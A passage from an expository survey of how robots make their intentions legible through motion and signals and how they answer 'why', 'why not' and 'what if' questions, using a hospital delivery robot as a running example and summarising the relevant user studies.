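The destination controller treats the two ends of the hallway as the robot's possible goals. A direct path to one end can't be mistaken for a path to the other, so the direct path is already the most legible, and the reward doesn't lead the robot to show which side it will pass on. The fixed-side controller places an imaginary goal on each side of the real destination and steers towards one. The researchers assigned the side at random, and the robot kept to it whatever the person did. The adaptive-side controller uses the same imaginary goals, but predicts from the person's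 current velocity which side they will take and chooses the other.

Social Momentum, an earlier method by Mavrogiannis and others, makes a robot's choice of passing side clearer without needing imaginary goals. When two people pass each other, they turn around a point between them, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on which side they pass. The controller calculates this rotation for the robot and the person. Its direction gives the passing side, and its size indicates how clear the choice has become. The robot then moves to reinforce whichever side is already emerging.

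| Controller | Time from safe clearance to closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

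The second column shows how long before the closest approach the two were on course to pass with at least 0.8 m between their centres. At the speeds in the experiment, 1.63 seconds means that they were on such a course when they were still a little over 2 m apart. With the destination controller, they were not on such a course until about the moment they passed. The three controllers that signal a side did significantly better on this measure than the other two.

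People also walked more smoothly with these three controllers. Their average acceleration, which rises when someone repeatedly speeds up and slows down, was significantly lower than with the destination controller (p < .01) or with no legibility reward (p < .05 or better). Participants found the destination controller more mentally and physically demanding, and more frustrating, than Social Momentum or the adaptive-side controller. Several said it ignored where they were. Making the wrong intention legible, in this case the destination, was therefore no better than leaving legibility out, and perhaps worse.

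A robot that moves aside early also gets out of the way, so some of the benefit may come from the extra room instead of communication. The clearance measure can't separate the two, because the robot's own swerve increases the predicted gap even if the person learns nothing from it. The fixed-side controller often chose the side that people don't normally use, and only 51% of its encounters ended on the usual side, compared with 81% for the destination controller. People still walked more smoothly around it, which suggests that an early, visible commitment is useful even when the robot picks the less convenient side.

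But people didn't rate the fixed-side controller as more competent than the one with no legibility reward, and some complained that it didn't adapt to them. No controller scored significantly better when participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going. The question's wording may explain this result, because it didn't mention the passing side, and everyone knew where the robot was going in a hallway with two ends.

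### When people aren't paying attention

In a second study, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller and the one with no legibility reward. Legible motion helped these distracted people about as much as it helped attentive ones. Goyal and colleagues had expected it to help distracted people more, because they have less capacity to resolve a conflict, but found no evidence of this.

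Distracted people accelerated less beside Social Momentum than beside the robot with no legibility reward (p < .05). They also tended to accelerate less beside the adaptive-side controller, but that difference wasn't significant. Safe clearance came 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 seconds without legibility. Yet participants' ratings of the three didn't differ significantly. They may have reacted to the robot's movement without thinking about it enough to form an opinion. Or they may have been concentrating on the passage and rated every robot about the same. The ratings did vary less than in the first study.

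The distraction was real but fairly mild. Participants walked at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11, and their ratings of mental demand roughly doubled, but 91% of them answered every question correctly. A visitor reading bad news on a phone may notice much less than they did. The attentive group also came from the first study, so people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

### Clutter, viewing angle and competing formulas

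In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch robot arms reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 objects crowded together. The arm stopped partway, and the participants ranked their guesses about its target. With both legible planners tested, their guesses were further from the right object in the crowded scene (p < .0001).

One planner was an established method by Bodden and colleagues. The researchers designed the other, which uses simulated forces to pull the arm towards its target and push it away from everything else. The two did equally well with five objects, but the new planner did better with 20. A method that works with a few objects may therefore be the wrong choice for a cluttered table. The researchers didn't test an ordinary efficient reach, so the experiment doesn't show that legible motion beats efficient motion in clutter.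 Some participants thought straight lines would have been easier to follow, and many found the new planner's sharp turns confusing.

Choosing between legibility formulas is hard because researchers usually compare the best path from their own formula with a path from one rival formula. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten formulas on the same set of handmade paths. They filmed a robot arm making eight reaches and cut each film off at four points. They asked 640 people online to guess the target and checked how closely each formula's scores followed the proportion of correct guesses.

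Most of the correlations were around .5 in size, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They may overstate how well the formulas work, because people guess better as a reach nears its end, so a formula could get part of its correlation just by scoring later clips higher. One formula did much better, but only because it uses people's guesses as an input. Of the rest, Wallkotter and colleagues recommend a version of Bodden's method that uses the velocity of the robot's hand.

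Dragan's formula did about as well as the others on the films. In a second test, with simulated videos and 102 people, it ranked a straight reach as clearer than another reach that people found easier to read. That test compared only two reaches, so one wrong ranking is weak evidence about the formula in general. The more useful finding was that people's success depended on where they watched from, which most of the formulas ignore. When the hospital robot moves to one side of the hallway, a person straight ahead can easily see the shift, but someone in a side doorway would see the robot come slightly nearer or go slightly further away, and might not notice.

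A better score also doesn't guarantee that people will find the result clear. *Legibot* (2024) reports that its path planner for service robots produced significantly more legible paths than a planner without a legibility term, but concludes that the paths still weren't highly legible.

### Lights, speech and gestures

A robot can supplement its motion with explicit signals. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of signalling from the same wheeled robot. One used only a strip of coloured lights, and the other used a small humanoid mounted on top, which spoke, turned its head and gestured. The researchers showed videos to 97 people online and the real robot to 139 visitors at a science museum in Munich.

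The humanoid was much better at announcing a turn. It looked and pointed left and said that it was turning, which was recognised as a turn in 77% of responses, compared with 33% for a moving yellow light modelled on a car's indicator. The answer options covered only whether the robot had announced a turn, so these figures don't show how many people knew which way it would go. The humanoid was also better at asking for attention, with 85% correct against 39% for a flashing white light. The gap was smaller for an error, at 91% against 77%, probably because people already associate red lights with something going wrong.

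The lights worked better than the humanoid when an obstacle blocked the robot's path. A red light led 77% of people to report an error, compared with 54% for the talking humanoid and 28% when it only gestured. The gap may partly reflect the choice of answers, since the humanoid was asking people to clear the way and someone who answered that it wanted attention wasn't really wrong.

Both kinds of signal were harder to understand in person. The average share of correct answers fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum, with the largest drop for the lights. Online viewers could replay the videos, while museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30 and saw the robot from different angles. A hospital is more like the museum, so a signal that people understand on video still needs to be tested in the hospital.

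People also differ in what they want to hear. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) describes a study in narrow hallways by Bautista and colleagues, in which newcomers strongly preferred an instruction to keep walking over an announcement that the robot would move aside. Experienced users preferred the announcement, which they found less intrusive. A hospital robot meets both groups every day but may not be able to tell a nurse from a visitor in time to choose the right message.

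### When legible motion is worth the detour

Legible motion is most useful when the robot could plausibly be doing either of two things and someone has to act before it is obvious which. Both conditions held for the third tea order and for people meeting the robot in the hallway. Legible motion may also give people time to correct a robot that is about to make a mistake. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) investigates this possibility.

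Efficient motion is enough when only one goal makes sense, or when nobody's next move depends on the robot's. Dragan and colleagues suggest that even functional motion might be enough for repetitive factory work in which people and robots have separate, known roles. They recommend predictable motion near people, because an odd-looking movement could make someone uncomfortable. A visitor in the hallway has to coordinate with the hospital robot, so the robot should move to one side early and change sides if the visitor is already heading for that side. A nurse waiting on the ward wouldn't benefit from either movement, since she can't see the robot and knows where it is going.

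This advice rests on small laboratory studies. The hallway participants came mostly from a university, with average ages of 22 and 24, and they met one robot at a time, which moved at no more than 0.33 m/s. Older patients, wheelchair users and crowds could respond differently. The distracted walkers moved more smoothly around the legible robot, but their ratings did not reflect this. A hospital that tries legible motion should therefore measure how early people step aside, because relying on a questionnaire alone could lead it to abandon something that works.

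## How does a robot answer "why?" and "why not?"

The hospital robot's motion can show people where it is going, but a nurse who wants to know why it chose corridor B has to ask.

### What people ask about plans

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) studied what people ask about plans. They showed animations of three plans to 15 people with no background in planning. In one plan a family crossed a river by boat, in another trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and in the third a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions, of which 151 (89.9%) were contrastive and concerned a specific decision.

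| Question | Number | Hospital example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 | "Why did you stop at the lift?" |
| Why this action here, rather than that one? | 35 | "Why did you take B instead of A?" |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 | "Why didn't you stop at the pharmacy?" |
| Why in this order? | 10 | "Why did you go to ward 3 before ward 4?" |
| Why outside this period, rather than only within it? | 6 | "Why did you deliver after ten, instead of between nine and ten?" |
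| Why at this time, rather than somewhat earlier or later? | 6 | "Why did you set off at nine, instead of ten minutes later?" |
| Why not within this period as well? | 2 | "Why didn't you also recharge between noon and one?" |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 | "How do you choose a route?" |

The 89.9% depends partly on how the researchers sorted the questions. If someone asked why the robot did something, they counted the question as asking why it did that rather than not doing it. Only 35 questions, about a fifth, named another action the person had expected instead. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) similarly treats "why did the car take road A?" as "why did it take road A rather than any other road?" This is a reasonable way to design a system, but it makes almost any "why?" contrastive by definition.

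The finding that people ask about specific decisions is firmer. The researchers asked for such questions only for the second and third animations. Participants could ask anything about the first, and 65 of their 67 questions still began with "why".

They had also received a detailed description of each task beforehand. Krarup and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people assessing a program that played the video game StarCraft mostly asked "what" questions, apparently because so much of the game was hidden from them. A nurse who can't see the robot's map might need to ask what information it has about corridor A before she asks why the robot avoided that corridor.

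### Replanning with the person's alternative

Krarup and colleagues answer a contrastive question by making the planner produce the plan the person expected. When the nurse asks "why B rather than A?", the software turns her alternative into a constraint that the robot must go through A. It adds this constraint to a copy of the planning model, which lists the available actions, their requirements and effects, the starting situation, the goal and the costs. The same planner solves the altered problem. The software then checks the new plan against the original model and shows the nurse both plans with the differences highlighted. She can then ask another question about either plan.

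Standard planners have no instruction for "you must use corridor A", so the researchers express it as a goal. They invent a fact, "has been through A", which is false at the start and becomes true only when the robot drives through A. The robot now has to bring supplies to the ward and make this fact true. To forbid corridor B, they invent the fact "has not been through B", which is true at the start and becomes false if the robot drives through B. The goal requires this fact to be true at the end. The planner doesn't change, so hospitals can keep the one they already trust. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of causal explanation in robots, notes that the method isn't limited to one kind of task.

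In the hospital, the comparison comes down to two sums:

$$\text{A: } 60 + 0.4 \times 120 = 108 \text{ seconds} \qquad \text{B: } 90 \text{ seconds}$$

B is 18 seconds faster on average, so the robot can say, "A takes 108 seconds on average because there is a 40% chance that it is blocked. B takes 90." The words "on average" matter because a trip through A takes either 60 seconds, if the corridor is clear, or 180, if it is blocked. A robot that says "A would have been slower" will be wrong on the 60% of trips when the corridor is clear and A would have been 30 seconds faster.

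Replanning is more useful when the reason for an action isn't obvious from the plan. In the researchers' warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver two pallets in about 20 minutes. Tom prepares the last shelf and then drives to another for no apparent reason. If the planner has to leave out this drive, the work takes 23.5 minutes, because Tom blocks the shelf where Jerry should deliver the second pallet and has to go back and fetch the pallet himself.

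The planner can also produce a plan that includes the action the user asked about without explaining why the original plan left it out. When the researchers asked why Tom hadn't prepared shelf 4, the new plan had Tom prepare it and then carry on much as before. When they tried a stricter constraint, that the action must contribute to the goal, the planner had Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again.

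The same could happen in the hospital if the nurse asked why the robot didn't enter A. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to go in and come out again. The fastest plan that includes entering A is then to go in, turn round and take B. This takes 100 seconds, which is less than going all the way through A. The nurse learns nothing useful from this plan, so the constraint has to require the robot to reach the ward through A.

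### Four answers to "why not A?"

The answer about the 18 seconds is the simplest kind, in which A is possible but worse. In other cases, A might be impossible or forbidden, or the robot might never have considered it.

If A is impossible, the planner finds no plan that uses it. In the warehouse, someone might ask why Tom prepares a shelf instead of picking up the second pallet straight away. If Tom did that, both robots would be holding pallets with no shelf ready, and they would be stuck because a robot can't prepare a shelf while holding a pallet.

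But a planner that finds nothing may have run out of time. Krarup and colleagues gave a planner 840 randomly generated questions, and it failed to find a plan for 86 of them within the time limit, usually three minutes. The researchers had already discarded the questions that were provably impossible, so it was unknown whether these 86 had a plan. In such a case, a robot can truthfully say "I couldn't find a way through A", but it would be guessing if it said "there is no way through A".

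*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous change, such as a robot that chooses corridors while its battery drains. No general procedure can decide whether such a system has a valid plan. Sarwar therefore uses bounded reachability analysis to work out the situations the system could reach within a set limit. If the goal isn't among them, no plan can reach it within that limit.

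Sarwar also looks for the reason a task is impossible. One of his methods splits the task into smaller problems at waypoints that any plan would have to pass through. If the robot can't complete a delivery, the nurse could learn that it can reach the lift but not the ward beyond it, which is more useful than hearing only that planning failed.

Suppose the hospital bars robots from corridor A during visiting hours. If an engineer enters this rule as a requirement, the planner will find no route through A, just as if a wall blocked it. The software can check whether the rule is the obstacle by removing it from a copy of the model and planning again. If a route through A appears, the nurse needs to know that the rule was the obstacle, because somebody may be able to waive it.

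The remaining possibility is that the planner never considered A. On large problems, planners often settle for a plan that works without checking whether it is the best. In the experiment by Krarup and colleagues, the random questions often led to better plans than the original on the harder problems. When that happens, the true answer to the question is that the robot had missed a better option. One question shortened a plan by about a third, from 256 units of time to 171.

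This complicates the answer even when A turns out to be worse. If the planner compared A with B before choosing, the 18-second difference caused the choice. If the planner never evaluated A and the software calculated the difference only after the nurse asked, the difference shows that B was a good choice but not why the robot made it. Presenting it as the cause would be a post hoc rationalisation, even though the arithmetic is right.

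If the robot's map doesn't include A, the robot can't consider it. Replanning won't help the nurse in that case, because the method requires her and the planner to use the same names for places and actions. The robot can only answer that it knows of no such corridor.

### Do people find the comparison useful?

Krarup and colleagues tested their system on 20 people, who questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied. Everyone saw the new plan beside the original, but the software highlighted the differences and costs for only half of them. The median rating of the explanations was 4 out of 5 with the highlighting and 3 without it.

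The study therefore shows that highlighting helps, but not whether contrastive answers are better than other kinds, because both groups got contrastive answers. The statistics also look too strong, because the reported p-value of about 0.0000001 is too small for the test result if each of the 20 people counts once. It fits a calculation that treated each questionnaire answer as if it came from a different person.

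Participants with the highlighted version spent an average of 24 minutes on it and asked roughly five questions. That might suit an engineer, but a nurse would be unlikely to spend that long questioning a delivery robot. The planner's speed is less of a concern. In the tests with random questions, the median extra time to find a first plan was under four seconds for every problem, although one question added nearly two minutes.

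Several participants wanted to know the logic behind the differences, and one asked for an answer as a sentence. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) describes a robot that compares two plans, picks out the facts that differ and turns them into a short account. The method selected relevant facts better than an earlier one and produced accounts that would take less time to say. The paper reports only objective measures of this kind and leaves a study with people for future work.

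### When the outcome is uncertain

The planner that Krarup and colleagues used gives each action a known duration, so it could handle corridor A only if an engineer entered 108 seconds as the length of the trip. A Markov decision process, or MDP, represents the uncertainty directly. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a cost or reward for each step. These probabilities depend only on the robot's current state and action, not on how it got there. Solving an MDP produces a policy, which gives the robot an action for every state it might reach.

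Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, compare the actions available in a state by calculating

$$\omega(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a,s')\,\rho_{s'}$$

Here $\delta(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\rho_{s'}$ is the expected cost of getting from $s'$ to the goal. If the robot enters corridor A, there is a 60% chance that the corridor is clear and the robot needs 60 more seconds, and a 40% chance that it is blocked and the robot needs 180. So $\omega$ is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 180 = 108 seconds for A and 90 seconds for B.

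This calculation changes one decision and assumes the robot acts as well as it can afterwards, so it answers "why didn't you take A this time?" If the nurse asks "why do you never take A?", the software has to find the best policy that takes A every time and compare that whole policy with the robot's current one.

An MDP can have hundreds of thousands of states, so Chen and colleagues explain only the critical ones, where the gap between the highest and lowest $\omega$ is larger than a threshold the user sets. The junction between A and B is critical with a threshold of 10 seconds, but at 30 seconds the robot would say nothing about it.

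For each critical state, the software can give two kinds of reason. The first, responsibility, is how much an action changes the result compared with the alternatives. In an example grid, the robot can go east or south from square 10. The expected number of remaining steps is 5.67 if it goes east and 9.67 if it goes south, so going east saves four. The second, constrictiveness, is how many important choices an action leaves open. Going east is more flexible because it leaves four options at later critical squares, compared with two for going south.

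The software then fills in a template, such as "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." The software calculates this reason by comparing the move with an alternative, but the sentence doesn't mention the alternative. For the nurse, "B is quicker on average than A" would be clearer.

In an online study, Chen and colleagues showed 100 people three maps with routes, each with seven types of explanation, and asked how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. People rated their understanding higher when a single move came with a reason. The shortest-route reason also increased trust, but the flexibility reason barely changed it, perhaps because flexibility is less directly connected to reaching the destination.

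Leaving out the less important moves saved reading time but lowered ratings of understanding. When people chose between descriptions of a whole route, 58% preferred the one that listed every move and 26% preferred the one limited to critical states. This is compatible with Miller's finding that people explain events selectively, because Miller's examples concern which causes to mention, whereas Chen and colleagues left out parts of the route. Someone may want complete directions but only one reason for each turn.

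The researchers predicted that the full version, which combined both kinds of reason with the selection of critical states, would improve understanding, but it didn't. According to the paper's summary, contrastive explanations increased understanding overall, but the detailed results support this only for explanations of single moves. These results reflect people's opinions of their own understanding. The study didn't test whether they could predict the robot's next move.

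### Correcting the person's picture of the task

So far, the robot has answered by comparing plans within its own model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this a soliloquy. If the nurse has different beliefs about the corridors, the plan may look foolish to her however clearly the robot describes it. They propose that the robot find the differences between its model and hers and tell her enough about them to make its plan look best to her too.

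*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation of this kind as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best one there as well. The robot usually looks for the smallest such update:

$$\min\,|\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that } \pi^{*} \text{ is optimal in } M_h + \mathcal{E}$$

The robot's plan is $\pi^{*}$, the person's model is $M_h$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of corrections taken from the robot's model.

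Suppose the nurse thinks that A takes 80 seconds when clear, that it is blocked 10% of the time, and that B takes 100 seconds. She agrees with the robot that a blockage adds 120 seconds. By her reckoning, A takes 80 + 0.1 × 120 = 92 seconds on average, so the robot should have taken it. Her model differs from the robot's in three places, which gives eight possible sets of corrections:

| What the robot corrects | A, on average | B | Looks best |
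| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 92 s | 100 s | A |
| A takes 60 s when clear | 72 s | 100 s | A |
| B takes 90 s | 92 s | 90 s | B |
| A is blocked 40% of the time | 128 s | 100 s | B |
| A takes 60 s when clear; B takes 90 s | 72 s | 90 s | A |
| A takes 60 s when clear; A is blocked 40% of the time | 108 s | 100 s | B |
| B takes 90 s; A is blocked 40% of the time | 128 s | 90 s | B |
| All three | 108 s | 90 s | B |

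The robot could tell her that B takes 90 seconds or that A is blocked 40% of the time, and either correction is enough on its own. Counting corrections can't settle which is better, because each option has only one. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value corrections differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

In this example, there is good reason to prefer the second explanation. If the robot only tells the nurse that B takes 90 seconds, she will accept its choice because B now looks 2 seconds faster than A. If she later walks through A and finds that it takes 60 seconds, A will look faster again and the explanation will no longer justify the choice. The correction about blockages will still justify it, whatever else she learns from the robot's model. According to Krarup and colleagues, Chakraborti's algorithms can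 look for explanations with this property, which are called monotonic.

To find the right set of corrections, a program can try single corrections first, then pairs, and so on. Three differences give only eight possible sets, but 20 give more than a million, and the program has to solve a planning problem to check each one.

A more basic difficulty is that the robot has to know what the nurse believes, and the original method assumes that it does. Krarup and colleagues cite later work that finds corrections for a range of beliefs the person might have, and their own replanning method avoids the problem by letting the person ask for whatever she is missing. Even with an accurate model of the person, the robot still has to decide how to use it. A 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, points out that the robot would also have to consider people's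 preferences and how much they can take in.

### Agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions

Some robots choose actions from a ready-made tree of goals and ways to achieve them, instead of searching for a plan. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that work this way, and they store their beliefs, their goals and the courses of action they have committed to separately. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how to use such a tree to answer contrastive questions, such as "Why did you do X instead of Y?"

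In his example, an agent wants coffee. It can get some from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, from a colleague called Ann if she is in her office, or from a shop if it has money. The agent takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it took its own card, it would give six reasons:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann wasn't in her office.
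- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program keeps only two of these reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The program finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate and drops the goals and choices above it. It leaves out Ann's absence, which helps to explain why the agent went to the kitchen but would have been just as relevant if the agent had borrowed a card.

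When the question doesn't name an alternative, the program considers every alternative the agent could have chosen and keeps any reason that applies to at least one of them. The answer is longer but less likely to omit the reason the person wanted. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive answers stayed about the same length while full answers grew beyond ten reasons.

Winikoff then compared full, contrastive and no explanations in an online study. He analysed 104 of 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or answered the trust questions inconsistently. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a rescue drone. Later, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario.

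They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. Their preference may depend on what they wanted to know. In one scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula and gives the contrastive explanation, "I did this because I have a spatula." This answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake, but not someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment, because it leaves out that the first side was ready.

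The drone's answer was worse. With a low battery, it flew towards a charging station and explained that it was flying there instead of charging because it wasn't at the station. It didn't mention the low battery, which most people would want to hear about. Both answers were correct for a question that few people would ask. Winikoff recommends letting people state the foil themselves. The hospital robot could also check by asking, "Do you mean instead of A?"

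People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones. With contrastive explanations, the median trust rating was 3.5 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, the medians were between 3.0 and 3.2, though the paper gives them in a different order in two places. But contrastive explanations didn't produce significantly more trust than no explanation.

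In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust. The full explanations were also repetitive. For example, when the pancake robot fetched the ingredients, it said that it hadn't collected the ingredients, hadn't collected everything it needed and wanted to collect everything it needed. Better-written full explanations might have inspired more confidence, so the study is weak evidence against long explanations in general.

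### When the model is missing or wrong

All these methods need a model that the software can read, change and run again, and a vision-language-action model may not allow this. Engineers could build a second, simpler model to answer questions, but they would have to show that it matches the network that controls the robot.

A readable model can also be out of date. Suppose porters cleared corridor A an hour ago, but the robot still puts the chance of a blockage at 40%. Replanning can't reveal the mistake because it uses the outdated estimate for both plans, and the check against the original model uses that estimate too.

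The robot should state the belief that made the difference as well as the result, so that the nurse can spot the mistake. She has nothing to check if it says only "B is 18 seconds quicker", but if it adds "I think there is a 40% chance that A is blocked", she can reply that she has just walked through A.

Model reconciliation carries another risk here because it changes the nurse's beliefs to match the robot's. If she has just seen that A is clear and then accepts the 40% estimate, she replaces a true belief with a false one. Krarup and colleagues also allow for the person to decide that the planner's model is deficient and keep her own plan. A hospital robot should also let her correct the estimate.

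Replanning also has to use the estimate the robot had when it made the choice. If the robot learns on the way that A is clear and lowers the chance of a blockage to 5%, replanning with the new figure gives 66 seconds for A, and the robot will seem to have chosen the slower corridor for no reason.

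## How does a robot answer "what if things had been different?"

The nurse may also want to know what the robot would have done if it had estimated a lower chance of a blockage, such as 5%. Replanning with that estimate shows this. Her question would be a counterfactual query, a question asked after the event about what the robot would have done, or what would have happened, in a different situation. "Why not A?" differs because it keeps the situation the same and changes only the choice.

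*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* puts both kinds of question at the top of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder, which runs from seeing to doing to imagining. According to the review, far fewer robotics researchers have worked on plans that a robot never carried out than on the plan it is following.

The hospital robot can easily work out what it would have chosen. If p is its estimate of the chance that A is blocked, the two corridors are equally fast on average when

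$$60 + 120p = 90, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.25$$

The robot would therefore have taken A if it had estimated the chance of a blockage at below 25%. The length of that trip is harder to estimate, because the time on one particular morning can differ greatly from the average.

### Replaying one morning

To answer a "what if" question, the robot needs a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that describes how some things determine others. Each endogenous variable has its own equation that sets its value, while exogenous variables get their values from outside the model.

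In the hospital, the exogenous variables are K, which is 1 if something is blocking corridor A and 0 if nothing is, and E, the robot's record of past blockages. The endogenous variables are the estimate p, the choice of corridor D and the travel time T:

$$p = \text{the share of past trips in } E \text{ on which A was blocked}$$

$$D = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } 60 + 120p < 90 \\ B & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad T = \begin{cases} 60 + 120K & \text{if } D = A \\ 90 & \text{if } D = B \end{cases}$$

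Suppose a bed was blocking A that morning, and the robot saw it from the far end when it reached the ward. The nurse asks how long the delivery would have taken if the robot's estimate had been 10%. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, describe three steps for answering such questions:

1. **Abduction:** Infer the hidden conditions of the actual event. The robot saw the bed, so K = 1.
2. **Intervention:** Change one variable and leave everything that doesn't depend on it alone. Here, p = 0.10 replaces the equation for p.
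3. **Prediction:** Recompute the rest. A now takes 72 seconds on average, so the robot chooses A. Because of the bed, the trip takes 60 + 120 = 180 seconds.

The lower estimate would have doubled the travel time. If the robot had skipped the first step, it would have answered 72 seconds, the trip time it would have expected before setting off.

The evidence may leave some doubt about the hidden conditions. Suppose the robot didn't see the bed but noticed that A's far door was shut. The door is shut during 60% of blockages and 20% of the rest of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing it shut raises the chance that A was blocked from 40% to 67%, so the trip through A would have taken 140 seconds on average. Robots often already have software that makes this kind of inference. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025), for example, uses a robot's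 state estimator for the abduction step.

The nurse might also ask, "What if A had been clear?" The robot can't see into A from the junction, so setting K to 0 doesn't change p, and the robot would still have taken B. She could easily misunderstand this answer, so the robot should add that it wouldn't have known A was clear.

Yang and colleagues apply the three steps to a robot arm that pushes a red block into a blue one. Their model infers the blocks' mass and friction from their motion. It then works out what would have happened if the arm had grasped the red block instead, keeping the same mass and friction but replacing the push with the contacts of a grasp. In this version, the red block may not hit the blue one.

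### The smallest change that would have mattered

The nurse may not know which values to ask about. The robot can instead search for the smallest change that would have led to the other choice and tell her, "I would have taken A if I had put the chance of a blockage below 25%." This helps her predict what it will do tomorrow. But changing any one of four numbers could have had the same effect:

| What changes | Actual value | Robot takes A if it is | Change needed |
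| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that A is blocked | 40% | Below 25% | −38% |
| Delay from a blockage | 120 s | Below 75 s | −38% |
| Time through A when clear | 60 s | Below 42 s | −30% |
| Time through B | 90 s | Above 108 s | +20% |

The designer has to decide how to measure the size of a change, because the choice affects which change is smallest. In percentage terms, the change to the time through B is the smallest. In seconds, it ties with the change to A's clear time, at 18 seconds each, and a change in probability can't be measured in seconds.

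A small change may also be impossible, or useless to the person asking. To get through A in 42 seconds, the robot would have to drive 43% faster, which may be unsafe. The nurse can't make B longer, but she can tell the robot that A is clear, so the 25% threshold is the most useful answer for her. A manager deciding how quickly porters should clear blockages would learn more from the 75-second figure.

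In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) point out that a search without a causal model may produce situations that can't occur, or identify as the cause something that merely accompanies it. They build their causal model from the robot's behaviour tree, a common type of control program that arranges checks and actions as branches. Some points in the tree require every branch to succeed, while others try one branch after another until one works. The software saves snapshots of the tree and the situation as the robot runs, so it can answer questions about earlier decisions.

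In an example from Love and colleagues, a robot runs a memory exercise in which a person has to repeat a sequence of symbols. The person gets it wrong, and the robot ends the exercise. A caregiver asks why the robot didn't repeat the sequence. The robot answers that the person's frustration level was 0.8 and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The answer is precise, but the caregiver would need to know what a frustration level of 0.7 looks like. The researchers report that their method gave correct answers in real time for a wide range of simulated trees.

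### Explaining a learned policy

A policy learned by trial and error has no tree that software can turn into a causal model. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues studied programs that learn which actions earn rewards. One played a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. The researchers specified by hand which variables affect which others, and their software estimated the equations relating them from the program's experience during training.

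When someone asks why the program didn't build barracks, the software works out a situation in which the program would have built them and compares it with the actual one. In the paper's example, the program had one supply depot and would have needed three. But users see only that more depots are desirable for destroying enemy units and buildings. The answer leaves out the number three, which would help people predict when the program will build barracks.

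In tests, the equations correctly predicted the policy's next action 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, because the method can't handle continuous actions accurately. Robots mostly move continuously, so the method may work poorly for them too.

In the study with people, 120 participants watched clips of the game. Three groups could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions about the program's actions, and a fourth got no explanations. Everyone then predicted the program's next action in eight new clips. People who had seen causal explanations got about 5.5 right on average, compared with 4.5 for people whose explanations only named relevant variables and 4.2 for people without explanations. Both differences were significant, but people given more detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than either of those two comparison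 groups. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly. The study supports causal explanations in general, but it didn't test answers to "what if?" questions.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents software that learns which variables affect which, but a person still has to supply the list of variables. That list is hard to write for a vision-language-action model. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) instead uses the neural network's components as variables. The method changes a component's value, holds selected others at the values they had in the actual run, and checks whether the robot would still have failed. This could help an engineer find a fault, but a nurse would need someone to explain the result.

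### Explaining a failure

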